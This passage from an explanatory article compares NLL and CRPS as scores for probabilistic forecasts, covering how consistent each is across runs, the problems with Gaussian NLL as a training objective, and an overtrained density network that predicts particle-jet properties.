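| Interval score | 0.803 to 0.992 | 5 of 5 |
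| NLL | 0.451 to 0.854 | 2 of 5 |
| Interval coverage | −0.161 to 0.850 | 0 of 5 |

The interval score rewards narrow prediction intervals that contain the outcome. Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals. Zhan and colleagues conclude that NLL is less reliable for this diagnostic.

This objection to NLL is weaker than it seems, because the relative error is the spread across runs divided by the average score. Dividing by the average works for CRPS, which is never negative and has a natural zero. But an average NLL can be close to zero just because of the unit of the predicted quantity, which makes the relative error enormous. Part of NLL's inconsistency may therefore come from the division. A tester who uses NLL should report its spread across runs in nats.

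The study also found a problem with NLL as a training objective. The Gaussian formula divides the correction to the mean by the predicted variance, so a network that starts with poor predictions can raise its variance and then almost stop improving its mean. A modified objective, β-NLL, weakens this effect and removed most of the irregular behaviour on the three datasets where the researchers tried it. The problem is a reason to be careful about training with Gaussian NLL, but it doesn't make NLL a worse score for the finished model.

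### An overtrained density network

*Estimating Spectrum-Free Information Bounds for Generative Surrogates Beyond Conditional Collapse* (Dumbre and Dube, 2026) compares how the two scores respond to overtraining. The paper's network predicts four properties of a particle jet, the spray of particles that a detector records, from the particle that started it. It outputs a joint density made of eight Gaussians.

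Validation NLL was best after 38 passes through the training data. Over the next 62 passes, NLL worsened by 0.046 nats, or 1.53%, while CRPS worsened by only 0.18%. Two repeats with different random seeds showed the same pattern.

Dumbre and Dube warn against comparing the percentages directly. NLL has no natural zero, and it was computed jointly over all four properties, while the CRPS was an average of four separate scores. The change in nats is easier to interpret. It means the geometric mean density that the overtrained network assigned to the true outcomes was about 4.5% lower.

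The change in CRPS also needs to be compared with the improvement that was possible. Dumbre and Dube estimated how much a forecast that makes the best possible use of the inputs could improve CRPS over one that ignores them. The improvement was only 1.3% to 3.5% for three of the four properties, and 28.7% for the fourth. The average loss of 0.18% is therefore less negligible than it looks, although we can't tell from the average which property it came from.

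A model can overfit even when its CRPS stays flat, so Dumbre and Dube recommend also monitoring likelihood or calibration. The same precaution applies when a model's errors stay small on noisy inputs but it understates its uncertainty, because CRPS may barely change.
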